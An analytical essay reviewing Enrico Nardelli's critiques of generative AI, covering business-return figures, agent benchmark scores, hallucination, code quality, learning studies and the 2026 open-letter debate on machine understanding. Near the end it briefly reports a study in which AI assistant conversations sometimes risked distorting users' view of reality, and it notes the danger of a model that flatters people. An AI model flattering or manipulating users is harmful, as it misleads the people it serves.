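By October 2025, Nardelli was citing business figures in his criticism. *The slop of generative AI* (Nardelli, 2025) opens with a newspaper that printed an article with the chatbot's closing offer to adapt it still in the text, and a consulting firm that refunded part of its fee for a government report containing invented citations. Nardelli agrees with his colleague Walter Quattrociocchi that people now mistake a text's coherence for its truth, which Quattrociocchi calls "epistemia".

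The article relies mostly on a figure from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In October Nardelli wrote that 95% of companies were getting no return on their investment, but in March 2026 he wrote that 95% of pilot projects had produced no measurable return. These claims differ because a company with one successful pilot out of ten would count as a success under the first but have nine failures under the second. The MIT team interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires from managers and reviewed some 300 public projects, all in the first half of 2025. That is enough evidence to show that many early projects had not yet produced a measurable financial return, but not to establish a percentage for companies in general.

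The team's explanation matters more for Nardelli's argument. The team found that individual workers became more productive, but the tools fitted badly into daily operations and did not learn from feedback. The 5% of companies that succeeded had asked vendors to adapt the tools to their own processes and data. If that is right, a lack of understanding can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the successful companies bought the same kind of technology. Nardelli says he anticipated the problem in his 2022 book, where he wrote that cognitive machines cannot adapt when conditions change. But he was writing about all computing systems, as he did again in an April 2025 post on digital transformation (Nardelli, 2025). Payroll software doesn't adapt by itself either, and companies have profited from it for decades by paying people to maintain it.

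More recent figures partly support him. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. Models improved over that year, so the lack of growth is some evidence against the expectation that profits would follow capability. But 37% is still far above 5%, even allowing for McKinsey's looser question, which counts any effect at all.

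In the other study Nardelli discussed in October, researchers from Stanford and BetterUp Labs surveyed 1,150 American workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks passable but lacks the substance needed to move a task forward. About 40% had received it in the previous month, mostly from colleagues of the same rank. The survey relies on people's judgment of their colleagues and doesn't measure how common shoddy work was before 2022. Still, this is the finding that his theory of projection explains best. The sender mistakes fluent paragraphs for finished thought, and the recipient has to discover that they aren't.

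*The Wonders of Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Nardelli, 2026) describes an eight-month study of workload at an American technology company of about 200 people, where generative AI tools made work more intense. Product managers and designers began writing code, engineers had to correct it, and staff filled lunch breaks with small tasks because starting one had become so easy. Nardelli is right to worry about exhaustion, but the problem arose because the tools were good enough for people to take on jobs they could not do before. Although the study is evidence that the technology can harm people, it is rather weak evidence that the technology performs badly.

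### From 2.5% to 41.3%

*Four reasons to scale back expectations for generative Artificial Intelligence* (Nardelli, 2026) is the most systematic version of this criticism. Nardelli argues that LLMs are not the route to general intelligence, that they still hallucinate, that they are too unreliable at expert level to raise companies' productivity, and that after $600 billion of investment there is still no viable business model. He cites the Remote Labor Index when discussing the business model.

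In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built this test from paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps, receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. People then judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Nardelli reports that leading systems completed 2.5% of the jobs "on average", but 2.5% was the best agent's score. The average was therefore lower, which supports his argument more strongly than he realised.

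He interpreted the result less carefully, writing that it confirmed, for now, the predictions of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would effectively perform about 5% of tasks in the American economy by 2035. The two similar percentages measure different things. Acemoglu's is a share of all the tasks in an economy over a decade, and depends on which tasks companies can profitably automate. The index gives the share of one set of projects that one agent could finish that autumn.

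Anthropic (2026) reported in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best result had risen from one project in forty to about two in five within thirteen months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, which was still more than eight times the earlier best.

Such a score can help estimate whether using the agent would save a client money. Suppose the client tries the agent on every project, pays a person to check the result, and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. If a share *p* of the agent's results is acceptable and checking costs a fraction *c* of the freelancer's fee, the expected cost is (*c* + 1 − *p*) times the fee. Ignoring the price of the AI and mistakes in checking, the client saves money whenever *c* is smaller than *p*. On a $600 project, checking had to cost less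 than $15 in October 2025, while at a score of 41.3% it can cost up to about $248.

So Nardelli was right in February that agents could not replace freelancers on such work, though his figure was soon out of date. The newest score doesn't show that they can now, since the agent still fails on nearly three projects in five. The index also leaves out work that involves dealing with a client or a team, where the knowledge of context that he says agents lack would matter most. Still, a client who follows his advice to scrutinise everything may save a good deal of money by using an agent, which was hardly possible a year earlier.

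### Hallucinations and symbolic methods

Nardelli puts the rate of hallucination between 15% and 25% and calls this unacceptable for most important decisions. He cites no study for this range, and the rate depends on what people ask. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. When the software company Vectara asked models to summarise a supplied text, the best ones that year added unsupported statements in only about 1% of cases. A lawyer looking for precedents and a manager condensing a memo therefore face very different risks, and Nardelli's range does not fit either of them.

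His underlying complaint, that the systems are unreliable, has held up better than the number. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading images, and not all were hallucinations. But the 86% figure is the relevant one for anyone using a model in a process that runs thousands of times a day.

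Nardelli goes further and says that the systems cannot learn from their mistakes as a new employee does, because they learn language statistically. A typical chatbot's network does stay the same while people use it, but his reason is wrong. An email program's spam filter can be entirely statistical and still improve each time a user marks a message as junk. Companies keep their models fixed between releases for cost and safety reasons, and even then an agent can keep notes on its mistakes and read them before its next attempt.

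In February Nardelli wrote that "major leaps in quality" would require combining the statistical approach with a symbolic one, and that it was far from clear when this would happen. A symbolic system represents concepts explicitly and applies rules to them, as a logic program or a calculator does. He doesn't say what would count as combining the two. Programmers already run language models inside a harness, which is software that calls tools, runs loops and checks results. Those tools include symbolic ones such as calculators, compilers and proof checkers. If a harness counts, the combination existed when he was writing. If he means that the model itself must work with symbols and rules, the jump on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against his claim, because it was a major leap and nothing public suggests that it came from such a redesign. He can still argue that the remaining errors need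 deeper integration, which may be true but is a smaller claim than his original one.

### Software developers

StartMAG published the article on programmers on 2 March 2026. Nardelli (2026) opens the English version, *The big illusion is over*, by saying that the tools are "genuinely useful in software development", because some readers won't reach the end. He criticises the promise, common among technology executives in 2023, that AI would replace most developers by 2025. He also cites the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

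Nardelli cites several kinds of evidence that AI-written code is worse. The company GitClear examined 211 million changed lines and found that the share deleted within two weeks of being added rose from 3.05% in 2020 to 5.67% in 2024, while the share of developers using AI went from zero to 63%. He admits that correlation is not causation but calls this a smoking gun, because he sees no other significant technological or organisational change in those years. But the period also included the pandemic, the move to working from home and, as he reports a few paragraphs earlier, 152,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2024.

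Nardelli writes that 45% of AI-generated code contains at least one of the ten most critical kinds of vulnerability, citing the security company Veracode. Veracode, though, gave the models tasks chosen because a known weakness could arise in them. The result shows that models often take the unsafe option where there is one, but it isn't a rate for all the code they write. CodeRabbit's finding of 1.7 times more issues in AI-generated code comes from 470 proposed changes on GitHub, and the company sells software for reviewing code.

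The evidence on productivity is better, and he reports it fairly even where it weakens the claim in his title. A Stanford group that studied more than 100 developers at large companies found average gains of 10% to 20%, with bigger gains on new and simple projects and much smaller ones on old and complicated projects. In a Stack Overflow survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 69% said that AI made them more productive, while 66% complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Most of these data describe the tools of 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Amodei was right about the direction of change, though he had the date wrong for the industry as a whole.

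Nardelli's position on whether AI will replace developers holds up fairly well, even though AI can write most of the code. Fortune (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in parts of the technology sector, which is far less than the disappearance of a profession. Nardelli had also described developers writing and refining a specification from which the AI produces the code. He thought it was too early to say where this would lead, but he may have underrated the observation, since it explains how AI can write most of the code while people keep their jobs.

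Nardelli's paragraph on beginners fits his title least well. The 15 largest Silicon Valley companies hired 25% fewer people with under a year's experience in 2024 because, he says, they believed AI could handle junior tasks. He considers the belief mistaken and the policy suicidal, since companies that hire no beginners will eventually have no experts. But whether the employer was right about AI makes little difference to a graduate looking for a first job.

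### Learn the subject first

Nardelli has never told people to avoid generative AI tools. In April 2025 he called them "extremely useful" as brute-force labor in a field the user knows well, and compared using them in an unfamiliar field to getting into a cockpit without training. His October article restates this advice by adapting Cato's *rem tene, verba sequentur* ("master the subject, and the words will follow") into *rem tene, mens mechanica te sustinebit* ("master the subject, and the mechanical mind will support you").

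The advice is sound where errors are serious and hard to see. As a general rule it is too strict, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who can't write a spreadsheet formula can see whether the total is right. In February 2026 Nardelli himself counted it as a benefit that the tools let people who don't know law or medicine get the gist of a legal or medical document, for which they would otherwise need an expert.

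Since 2023, Nardelli's main argument about pupils has been that generative AI deprives them of practice. *Generative AI and learning* (Nardelli 2026), published in Italian on 15 June, supports this with experiments. In one, by researchers at Anthropic, 52 junior software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant finished slightly faster but averaged 50% on a later test of what they had learned, against 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, engineers who delegated nearly everything scored below 40%, while those who used the assistant to check their own work and explain how things worked scored above 67%. Nardelli notes that the sample was small and that the researchers did not claim the style of use had caused the difference; stronger engineers may ask better questions.

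He also describes a study of about a thousand upper secondary pupils learning mathematics. AI improved their results on exercises, but they did worse once they lost access to it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports that they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had the tool. This harm was largely avoided with a version that gave only hints prepared with teachers. Nardelli concludes that pupils should have only constrained tools of this kind, but concedes that this seems impossible to achieve at home and makes more work for teachers.

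This evidence is more convincing than what he offered two months earlier on screens in general. *Digital Tools and Learning* relied on US Senate testimony by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who links heavier use of digital devices to lower scores in reading, mathematics and science. Nardelli grants that this is a correlation but says it is hard to identify any other cause, much as he did with GitClear. The mathematics study directly compared pupils with and without the tool, so it doesn't depend on ruling out everything else that changed over twenty years.

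Nardelli said in 2024 that pupils would lose the practice even if every answer were correct, so better models will not remove this harm. They could also make his advice to adults harder to follow. People who find a mistake in every fifth answer keep checking, but most will have stopped after a hundred good answers. Nardelli cites the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in the early 1980s, in which a machine that takes over routine work leaves people out of practice for the exceptions they still have to handle.

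### Does poor performance follow from a lack of understanding?

Nardelli concludes that the system cannot replace people because it does not understand. This assumes that doing the work reliably requires understanding it. He doesn't defend that assumption, and it is false as a general claim, since a calculator understands nothing and is more reliable at arithmetic than any accountant. Understanding in Searle's sense is independent of performance, so neither the earlier score of 2.5% nor the later 41.3% is evidence of whether the system understands.

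A narrower and more plausible premise is that a system that only continues familiar patterns should fail in situations that nobody wrote rules for. Much paid work consists of such situations, unlike arithmetic, which follows fixed rules. Bender and Koller made the same prediction with their example of the octopus and the bear. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that this held for most professional work. But the premise makes the claim about meaning testable. If someone expects a system without understanding to fail at nearly all such projects, and it completes two in five, they have to give up the expectation or accept that the system understands something.

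In February, Nardelli attributed the models' success in professional examinations to memorised test material, which is a fair suspicion when the tests are public. This explanation is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, whose makers keep most of the projects private. It also fits badly with his own example from that month, the use of AI to evaluate the scientific rigor of papers in theoretical computer science. In that case, 81% of the authors said the AI had helped to make their papers clearer and more readable. Nardelli lists this among routine tasks, but finding a gap in a new proof is not routine, and the proof is not in the training data.

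Nardelli would lose little by dropping the premise. His claim about meaning would again rest on Searle's principle, as it did in 2023. The tools' mistakes are reason enough for his advice to check what they produce, just as engineers check one another's bridge calculations without doubting that their colleagues understand bridges.

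## The open letter of May 2026 and the objections to it

In May 2026 Nardelli asked other academics to sign an open letter setting out his account of what generative AI systems are. He promoted the letter, whose title means "A realistic view of artificial intelligence", with Walter Quattrociocchi, a professor of data science at Sapienza University of Rome. They presented it at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. Juan Carlos De Martin announced it on the Nexa list on 7 May (De Martin 2026, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*), and that evening Nardelli wrote that several dozen colleagues had expressed agreement.

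The letter covers what generative AI is, whether it "understands", where it works, how close general intelligence is, and the risk of misunderstanding all this. According to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026), the letter's promoters acknowledge "impressive and unexpected" technical results and reject portrayals of AI as either a saviour or a catastrophe. They write that when the systems seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data, and that they have no direct access to the world and no mechanism of their own for checking what they produce. They add that the systems are very good at reorganising information already in the data but do not build world models "in the sense in which human beings do". They invite computer scientists and scholars in other fields to help explain to the public what the technology is and is not.

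These claims are weaker than Nardelli's 2023 statement that chatbots have no real understanding. The letter denies only that these systems understand "in the human sense". Someone who believes that a model has some other kind of world model, like the one researchers found in the Othello network, could sign it without contradiction.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi's research on epistemia, the habit of mistaking a text's coherence for its truth, supplied part of the background. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, had six language models rate the reliability of news websites and compared the results with ratings from two specialist organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had models and people without special training follow the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying a rating.

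The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but the models used different criteria than the people did. Loru and colleagues suggest that associations between words may influence a model's rating where a person would consider the context. That is a good reason to test the models on unusual websites, where the two methods could produce different ratings. It is weaker evidence that the models do not judge at all, since two human editors can also reach the same verdict using different criteria.

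The word "epistemia" also covers two mistakes. A model may rate a website by its style, and a reader may trust a model because it writes well. The experiment concerns the model's mistake, while Nardelli mostly worries about the reader's.

### "Understanding in the human sense"

Giuseppe Attardi, who had defended word embeddings on the list in 2023, refused to sign. In the thread *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), he argued that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to deny that a system has it. He also thought the question irrelevant. In his view, the systems certainly work differently from a brain, but they should be judged by whether they can do the tasks people give them.

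The objection about definitions is too strong. Nobody has a definition of love that everyone accepts, yet it is safe to say that a thermostat is not in love. But language models are a disputed case, so Nardelli does need to say which part of human understanding they lack. His answer on the list was experience. He wrote that someone who had read every novel but had never felt love, hatred, happiness or sadness would understand nothing of the world. For this reason, he considers psychotherapy the most delicate and dangerous use of chatbots. His answer does provide a criterion, which is plausible for understanding grief but much less so for understanding tides or tax law.

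Giacomo Tesio shares Nardelli's conclusion but rejected this reason for it, because he thinks it is easy enough to connect sensors and motors to the software. In his view, words have meaning when a mind chooses them to convey a thought, and no mind does so when a model produces text. Another member, Stefano Borroni Barale, replied that a body is necessary after all and that sensors are toys compared with human sense organs. All three agreed that the models do not understand but disagreed about what was missing, and this disagreement supports Attardi's complaint better than his own argument does.

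Nardelli also wrote that a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet and a simulated fire does not burn anyone, though both simulations can be very useful. Searle had used nearly the same comparison in 1980. It shows that a simulation need not have the properties of the thing it simulates, but some simulations do. A program that simulates adding two numbers really adds them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The comparison does not help to settle the point in dispute, which is whether understanding is more like a hurricane or addition in this respect.

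Attardi (2026) replied "So what?" to the examples of the hurricane and the novels. He wrote that nobody claims a model is identical to the phenomena it deals with, and that computer scientists should leave consciousness to philosophers. This fits his view that only performance matters, but he departed from that view the same day, when he wrote that the literature used in training is rich enough for AI "to understand the structure of the world". That is a claim about understanding, so he needs to define the term as much as Nardelli does.

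### Is a product more than its model?

Guido Vetere objected to the letter's description of the technology. He pointed out that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now differ less in their basic models than in the harness around them. The promoters therefore had to reconsider what they had written about access to the world and means of checking. Vetere also asked whether people know the Earth is not flat because they have seen it. Most have learned it from what others wrote, so a lack of direct access to the world does not by itself rule out knowledge.

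Nardelli replied that the products rest on LLMs, so what they produce comes from LLMs, and that the accessories do not change their basic nature. To Vetere this was like saying that cars move on wheels and therefore are wheels. On 8 May he offered an experiment. If a user asks Anthropic's model Sonnet what the weather will be in Paris tomorrow, it answers with something like sunshine, a high of 24°C and a 20% chance of rain. "What statistics do we have about the future?" he asked. He described the process roughly as follows:

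1. The software classifies the question as a request for a forecast.
2. It selects a suitable tool, such as a weather service.
3. It extracts the details the tool needs, here "Paris" and "tomorrow".
4. It calls the service and compares the results if there are several.
5. It gives the data to the language model, with an instruction to base the answer on them.
6. The model writes the sentence.

Vetere's question was badly chosen, because a 20% chance of rain is itself a statistic about the future. His evidence was also indirect, since the half a million lines of leaked code he cited came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, not from the chatbot that answers questions about Paris. His example still works, though, because the figure of 24°C came from a meteorological service and could not have come from patterns in old text.

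Silvia Crafa, another list member, then asked whether one could say that the platform predicts the weather service's output as the most probable token, so that the whole system still rests on probabilities. Andrea Bolioli said no, while Vetere granted that probabilistic components probably classify the question and extract the details. Crafa was closer to the truth than Bolioli allowed, because in the usual design the language model itself writes the request to the tool, token by token. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

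A numerical example shows why both sides could feel they were right. Suppose a model without tools gives "24" a probability of 0.1 as the next token, because many temperatures are plausible for Paris in May. With the forecast in its input, the same model might give "24" a probability of 0.99. The model predicts the next token in both cases, as Nardelli insists, but in the second case the prediction depends on a measurement of the atmosphere, as Vetere insists. The term "next-token predictor" describes how the model produces text without specifying what that text depends on.

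The letter's sentence about access to the world is therefore misleading about the products people use, although it is true of a network on its own. In March, Nardelli had described the coupling of statistical and symbolic methods as still missing. Software that connects a model to a calculator already provides some of that coupling, so the reply that accessories change nothing also fits badly with what he wrote then.

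None of this shows that the product understands anything. An ordinary weather app has the same access to the forecast, and nobody credits it with understanding. Vetere himself placed the knowledge in databases and sensors and left the language model only to polish the sentence, which is close to Nardelli's opinion of the model. Vetere's comparison with the car has the same form as the old reply to Searle that understanding belongs to the whole room and not to the man inside. Like that reply, it shows only that a whole does not necessarily lack what one of its parts lacks.

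### The burden of proof and OpenAI's study

Nardelli told Vetere that it was up to him to prove that the platforms do much more than predict the next token. He wrote that opinions on scientific matters need extensive and robust experimental evidence, and that from then on he would answer only arguments that had it. Borroni Barale went further and said that a new theory "remains false" until there is enough evidence for it, though an unproved theory may be true.

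The demand is reasonable, but it applies to Nardelli too. The letter contains positive claims about how the systems work, and its promoters want academics to teach those claims to the public. Nardelli cited a Computerworld article for the claim that LLMs work exactly as next-token predictors. According to the article, a study by OpenAI researchers found that models will always produce plausible falsehoods, even with perfect data, because of "fundamental statistical and computational limits".

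The study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Adam Kalai and colleagues, makes a different argument. It begins with a model that has had only the first stage of training, on text without errors. Anyone can use such a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Producing valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them, and the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

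Kalai and colleagues then argue that the errors survive later training because of the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a stated level of confidence. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the model does better to say "I don't know" unless its chance of being right is above 90%.

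The study does not support the word "always". Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for models at that first stage, since a model can decline to answer. They also state that their analysis does not rely on the properties of next-word prediction, which Nardelli wanted the study to confirm. The study supports his warning that fluent answers can be false, and gives a better reason for it than he did. It provides no evidence about whether a model understands the answers it gets right.

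### Do the models only rearrange their data?

Attardi claimed there were many results nobody could obtain by reorganising information already in the data. Tesio asked for a couple of reproducible examples. Attardi named proofs of unsolved mathematical problems, work in theoretical physics, and an article by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Nardelli dismissed the evidence as a YouTube video and an opinion piece.

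He was wrong about Knuth. *Claude's Cycles* (2026) concerns a problem Knuth had been working on, which was to divide the connections of a certain network into three closed tours that each visit every point. Claude found a construction for networks of odd size, and Knuth proved that it works. Knuth's surprise is an opinion, but any mathematician can check the construction and the proof.

Two days later, Attardi (2026) also cited Anthropic research on what happens inside a model. In this research, one model describes another's internal numerical values in ordinary language, and a third tries to reconstruct the values from that description, to test how much the description captured. The researchers found that when the model under study wrote rhyming verse, it had selected a rhyme well before the end of the line. A system can therefore produce one token at a time and still prepare for later ones.

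Attardi concluded that a single counterexample was enough to refute the claim that models can only reorganise their data. Nardelli complained that Attardi attributed to the letter things it did not say, and he had a point, because the sentence Attardi quoted says that the systems are very good at reorganising information, without the word "only". But the promoters also wrote that the systems combine learned patterns when they seem to reason, and most readers would interpret the two sentences together much as Attardi did.

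Stefano Quintarelli had asked on the list whether other causes might explain such achievements. When a model passes a professional examination, the obvious possibility is that it has seen the answers. But Claude is unlikely to have memorised a construction that Knuth himself was still looking for. Calling the construction a rearrangement because Claude built it from ideas in the training data does not distinguish Claude from people, since every mathematician also builds on existing ideas.

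Nardelli had already allowed for results like Claude's. On 7 May, in reply to Attardi, he granted that a textual description can be enough to understand reality in mathematics, because mathematics does not depend on any physical support. In the rest of science, he said, reality is always the final test. Given this concession, a result about an abstract network does not by itself refute his argument, since it does not show that a model understands hurricanes or grief.

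However, this weakens Nardelli's earlier argument, which applied to all subjects. The man in Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese even when the questions are about prime numbers, and a machine still has no body when it works on geometry. If text can be enough in mathematics, neither manipulating symbols nor lacking a body can be the reason for denying that a model understands a proof. Nardelli would have to find another reason or limit his claim to other subjects.

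The border is also hard to draw. Attardi answered that the formulas of physics describe physical phenomena well enough to send satellites into orbit. Experiments determine whether a physical theory is true, but not whether someone has calculated its consequences correctly. Human theorists also have to wait for experiments, and nobody concludes from this that they understand nothing.

### A petition about a disputed question

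Attardi and Vetere also objected to the form of the letter. Attardi thought it unacceptable to ask a whole scientific community to spread one group's interpretation. Nardelli answered that asking people to support a view is perfectly legitimate and that Attardi was implicitly doing the same on the list. He was right that an invitation forces nobody. Vetere's objection is harder to answer. He called the petition an appeal to academic authority on a controversial matter and said a survey would have been more honest. A petition shows only how many people agree, whereas a survey might well have shown a divided field, since language-processing researchers had split about evenly on the question of understanding in the 2022 poll.

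Attardi wanted the community to put its effort into research instead, through a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Bolioli replied that people could sign the letter and still want the laboratory. He thought the letter was meant to keep non-experts from becoming infatuated with the systems or unable to do anything without asking them.

Nardelli's own message of 8 May suggests that this was closer to his main concern. He agreed with Quintarelli that the tools are useful even though they do not think, and wrote that "the real challenge is social". As evidence, he cited an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with AI assistants, which looked for cases where a user risked forming a distorted view of reality or acting against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed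 relationships, and users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings. The same day he quoted an MIT study of essay writing in which people who used an LLM did worse over four months than those who relied on their own brains. The study had only 54 participants, of whom 18 took part in the last session.

Both findings would be just as worrying if the models understood every word, since a model that flatters people is more dangerous if it understands them. In the English version of his June article on learning, Nardelli starts by distinguishing between users. He separates primary, secondary, university and vocational students, and treats students' needs separately from those of teachers and administrative staff. Rules for schools can use distinctions like these, because a teacher who drafts a worksheet with a chatbot faces very different risks from a child who is learning to write.
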